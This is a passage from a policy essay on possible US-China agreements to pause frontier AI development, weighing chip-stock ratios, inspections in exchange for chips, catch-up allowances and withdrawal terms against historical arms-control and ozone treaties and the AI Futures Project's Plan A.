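| 1 to 1 | 14.4 million | +12.4 million | 2.0 million |

The United States would gain most from a ratio fixed near the present one, and China would object, as Japan eventually did. The 1922 naval ratio would require China to add chips equal to more than seven times Huawei's 2026 output, or the United States to switch off more than three-quarters of its chips. A ratio of three to one is more plausible, and China could reach it by importing 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would cost nearly $90 billion at the 2025 price of an H100.

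Japan's experience is a reason to let the ratio narrow, perhaps from seven to one at signing to three to one after five years. China would then have something to lose by leaving early. Washington would object that it was permanently giving up part of its lead in return for good behavior, and a future Congress might refuse to continue.

Chips are also harder to measure in a common unit than warships, which were measured in tons. China's H20s, for example, have low arithmetic speed but are much better at inference because their memory is fast. American negotiators would want to count memory speed, which would raise China's total, and Chinese negotiators would want to count only arithmetic speed. Stocks of AI compute grow much faster than fleets did, so inspectors would have to recount constantly.

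### Equal limits on what inspectors can count

The first Soviet-American agreement to limit offensive nuclear weapons, part of the SALT I accords of May 1972, applied to missile launchers. It froze land-based launchers at the number already built or under construction, about 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet. It capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each country could see the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

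The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads and far more long-range bombers. The United States had also begun to fit single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The agreement limited neither warheads nor bombers.

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the higher Soviet numbers, and within a few months Congress adopted his resolution asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two governments agreed in principle to a limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers each. The Soviet Union had meanwhile mastered multiple warheads, and because its missiles were larger, each could carry more of them. Multiple warheads had been an American advantage, but by the end of the decade the Soviet ones were one of Washington's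 main worries.

Equal caps on training with unlimited inference would resemble SALT I, which limited missile launchers but not warheads. Inspectors would measure training runs, where the two countries would be equal, but the United States could use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of the permitted models for longer. Washington would gain, and Beijing would object if it expected the inference advantage to last. Because China's chip output is growing slowly, that advantage could last much longer than the American lead in warheads did.

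This design would be politically easier in Washington than any other. Jackson's resolution shows that legislators may judge a treaty by its most visible number, even when their own country is ahead in what the treaty leaves out. An equal FLOP limit would pass that test, but a treaty that let China train larger models than American companies would not. Appearances would matter a great deal because a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An equal limit would also partly meet CCTV's demand that the rules bind American companies equally.

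### A later deadline for the follower

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its limits cover each country's production and consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does. Rich countries made and used most CFCs, and their chemical companies led the development of substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year.

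A delay alone did not persuade the largest developing countries to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay poorer countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with non-members. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production and use by 1996, and developing countries had to do so by 2010.

There was some cheating. In the 1990s, smugglers carried CFCs into rich countries, where they had become scarce. In 2018, scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of one banned chemical than lawful sources could explain, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Chinese authorities increased enforcement, and the emissions fell. AI has nothing like the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can find evidence of cheating anywhere in the world.

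The equivalent for AI is a catch-up allowance, which would give Chinese companies until a set deadline to reach a common ceiling. On Gan's assumptions, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, so the extra time could be one or two years instead of ten. China would gain, but Washington would object because Chinese models equal to American ones might threaten American power, a concern that hardly arose with CFCs. American companies might also try to evade the halt by moving training to China during the extra years.

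The fund suggests a different kind of allowance. Washington could give Chinese companies an American model that is already at the ceiling, instead of letting them train toward it and risk one of them overshooting. Nobody would have to start a large training run, and China would catch up on the first day. But Beijing may not trust an American model any more than it trusts American chips, and the companies that built the model would demand compensation.

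### Chips in return for inspection

Trading chips for inspectors' access fits both governments' needs most closely. China would receive chips in installments, each due after a step that inspectors could confirm: a full declaration of its existing stock, visits to declared sites, then inspectors inside its laboratories. The new chips would go only to declared data centers. If the installments raised China's stock to a third of the American stock over four years, each would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, not much less than Huawei makes in a year.

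China would gain compute, and an amnesty for smuggled chips could be part of the first step. The United States would gain the access it needs to trust a halt. It could also punish small violations moderately, by delaying the next installment of chips without abandoning the treaty. American opponents would say that chips for civilian data centers also strengthen China's military, as FDD says of the H200 sales. Beijing would object to depending on American deliveries and to showing a rival its laboratories. Chips might make up for lost commercial advantage, but they would be poor compensation for exposing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to inspection.

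Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly whether the trade would be worthwhile for Washington. With a third of America's compute, China would do research at about 58% of the American speed, compared with 38% now. The response window would start at between 6.0 and 7.6 months, barely enough at Gan's monitoring cost, which requires 6.89 months. But if the access gained in exchange for the chips halved that cost, 3.45 months would be enough, and the pause could last about a year, compared with about four months without the trade. The trade could therefore be worthwhile, provided it made cheating much easier to find. Giving up chips for weak inspections would leave the United States worse off than no trade at all.

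### How Plan A treats chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July 2026, is the fullest account of a deal built around chips. In announcing *AI 2040*, the project called the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The two governments first order the few companies that design or make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they put auditors in the factories. Then they trace existing chips through sales records and the large sites that hold most of them. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips go into licensed data centers called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can check monitoring equipment that would take another year or two to develop.

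If each country hid the remaining 1.5% of its present stock, China would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 216,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect closer to 5% of the world's chips to remain unaccounted for, so the project's 1.5% may be optimistic. The project calculates that a secret program with only 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason to reach the goal by 2040 rather than pause for fifty years.

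Under the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause at expert level would last from 2035 to 2040, but the governments could extend it indefinitely if the safety research had not succeeded. The research clusters would have to publish nearly everything, while customers' use of AI would stay private.

The plan addresses each country's share of chips less directly, without a ratio like the one for battleships. It limits the growth of compute and robots to about one doubling a year, and governments auction permits for the new capacity. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, since few people would still have jobs.

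A common growth limit would preserve the ratio between American and Chinese chip stocks at signing. If the stocks at the end of 2025 doubled every year for five years, the United States would have about 460 million H100-equivalents and China about 64 million. The ratio would still be seven to one, but the difference would have grown from 12 million to nearly 400 million. If companies could trade permits across borders, the difference might grow further, since American companies earn far more from AI and could outbid Chinese ones.

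The share matters even more because Plan A deliberately slows improvements in training methods and relies mainly on more compute to make models more capable. Beijing would get equal models, published methods and a veto over the ceiling, but it would still have fewer chips than the United States unless it negotiated a separate allowance. The plan gives China very little on chips, though some of its critics think it gives China too much.

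In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its contributors prefers a version that restricts the supply of chips and lets research on methods continue. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. China would probably find it more attractive than the original because America's stock of chips would grow more slowly. American chip companies would fight it.

The project's leader, Kokotajlo, has also changed his mind about the order of steps and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing one slows the other. This approach wouldn't require trading chips, and it would be a sacrifice, which Beijing would find more convincing than further warnings about risk. But part of China's progress comes from its own research, so the American lead would shrink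 while the United States waited for a response. Kokotajlo's near-term suggestions include either enforcing export controls properly or repealing them, which doesn't settle the dispute over leverage.

The project's own estimate is a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like its plan. Friedman quotes a lower range, 3% to 15%, along with the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

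### How a party could leave

Given those odds, both governments would read the exit terms closely. The 1922 treaty ran until at least the end of 1936, and a country had to give two years' notice to leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its navy began designing the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built, that same year. It started building the hull in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The notice period warned the other powers but also gave Japan time to prepare.

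SALT I lasted five years, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The companion treaty on missile defenses had the same clause, and the United States used it to withdraw in 2002. The Montreal Protocol lets a member leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but no country has left. Its ban on trade with outsiders made leaving expensive. An AI agreement could copy this by allowing sales of advanced chips only to members, which would give China a reason to stay for as long as it needed foreign chips.

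Six months' notice of withdrawal would be short for AI, since Chinese models lag by about that long on average. During that time both countries would still have to obey the halt, but they could write code, hire researchers and plan their first training runs. Two years would leave more time both to negotiate and to hide preparations.

The United States has more chips, so it could restart AI development faster than China if the agreement ended. It could therefore threaten lawful withdrawal to demand better terms, and the threat would become stronger as it built more data centers. China would want a long notice period and some way to offset the chips added since signing, while the United States would prefer to be able to leave quickly and keep those chips.

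Plan A addresses this with a provision for destroying the chips added since signing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that such a drastic measure is needed because, by the time the deal broke down, the world would have so many more chips that the new race would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. How bad that is depends on how dangerous a race would be today. If it would almost certainly end in human extinction, making it a hundred times faster cannot add much risk. But if the risk today is only 10%, partly because scarce compute keeps progress slow, a failed agreement could leave the world in much more danger than no agreement.

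The threat of destruction might also deter governments from signing. The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* compares it with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. A dangerous AI program would give no such signal, and experts would disagree about the danger. Each government would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival able to cripple its economy. Beijing might worry, for example, that an unstable American president would use that power. Withholding the next installment of chips is a weaker response to a violation, but a government could do it without wrecking both economies, so its rival is more likely to believe the threat.
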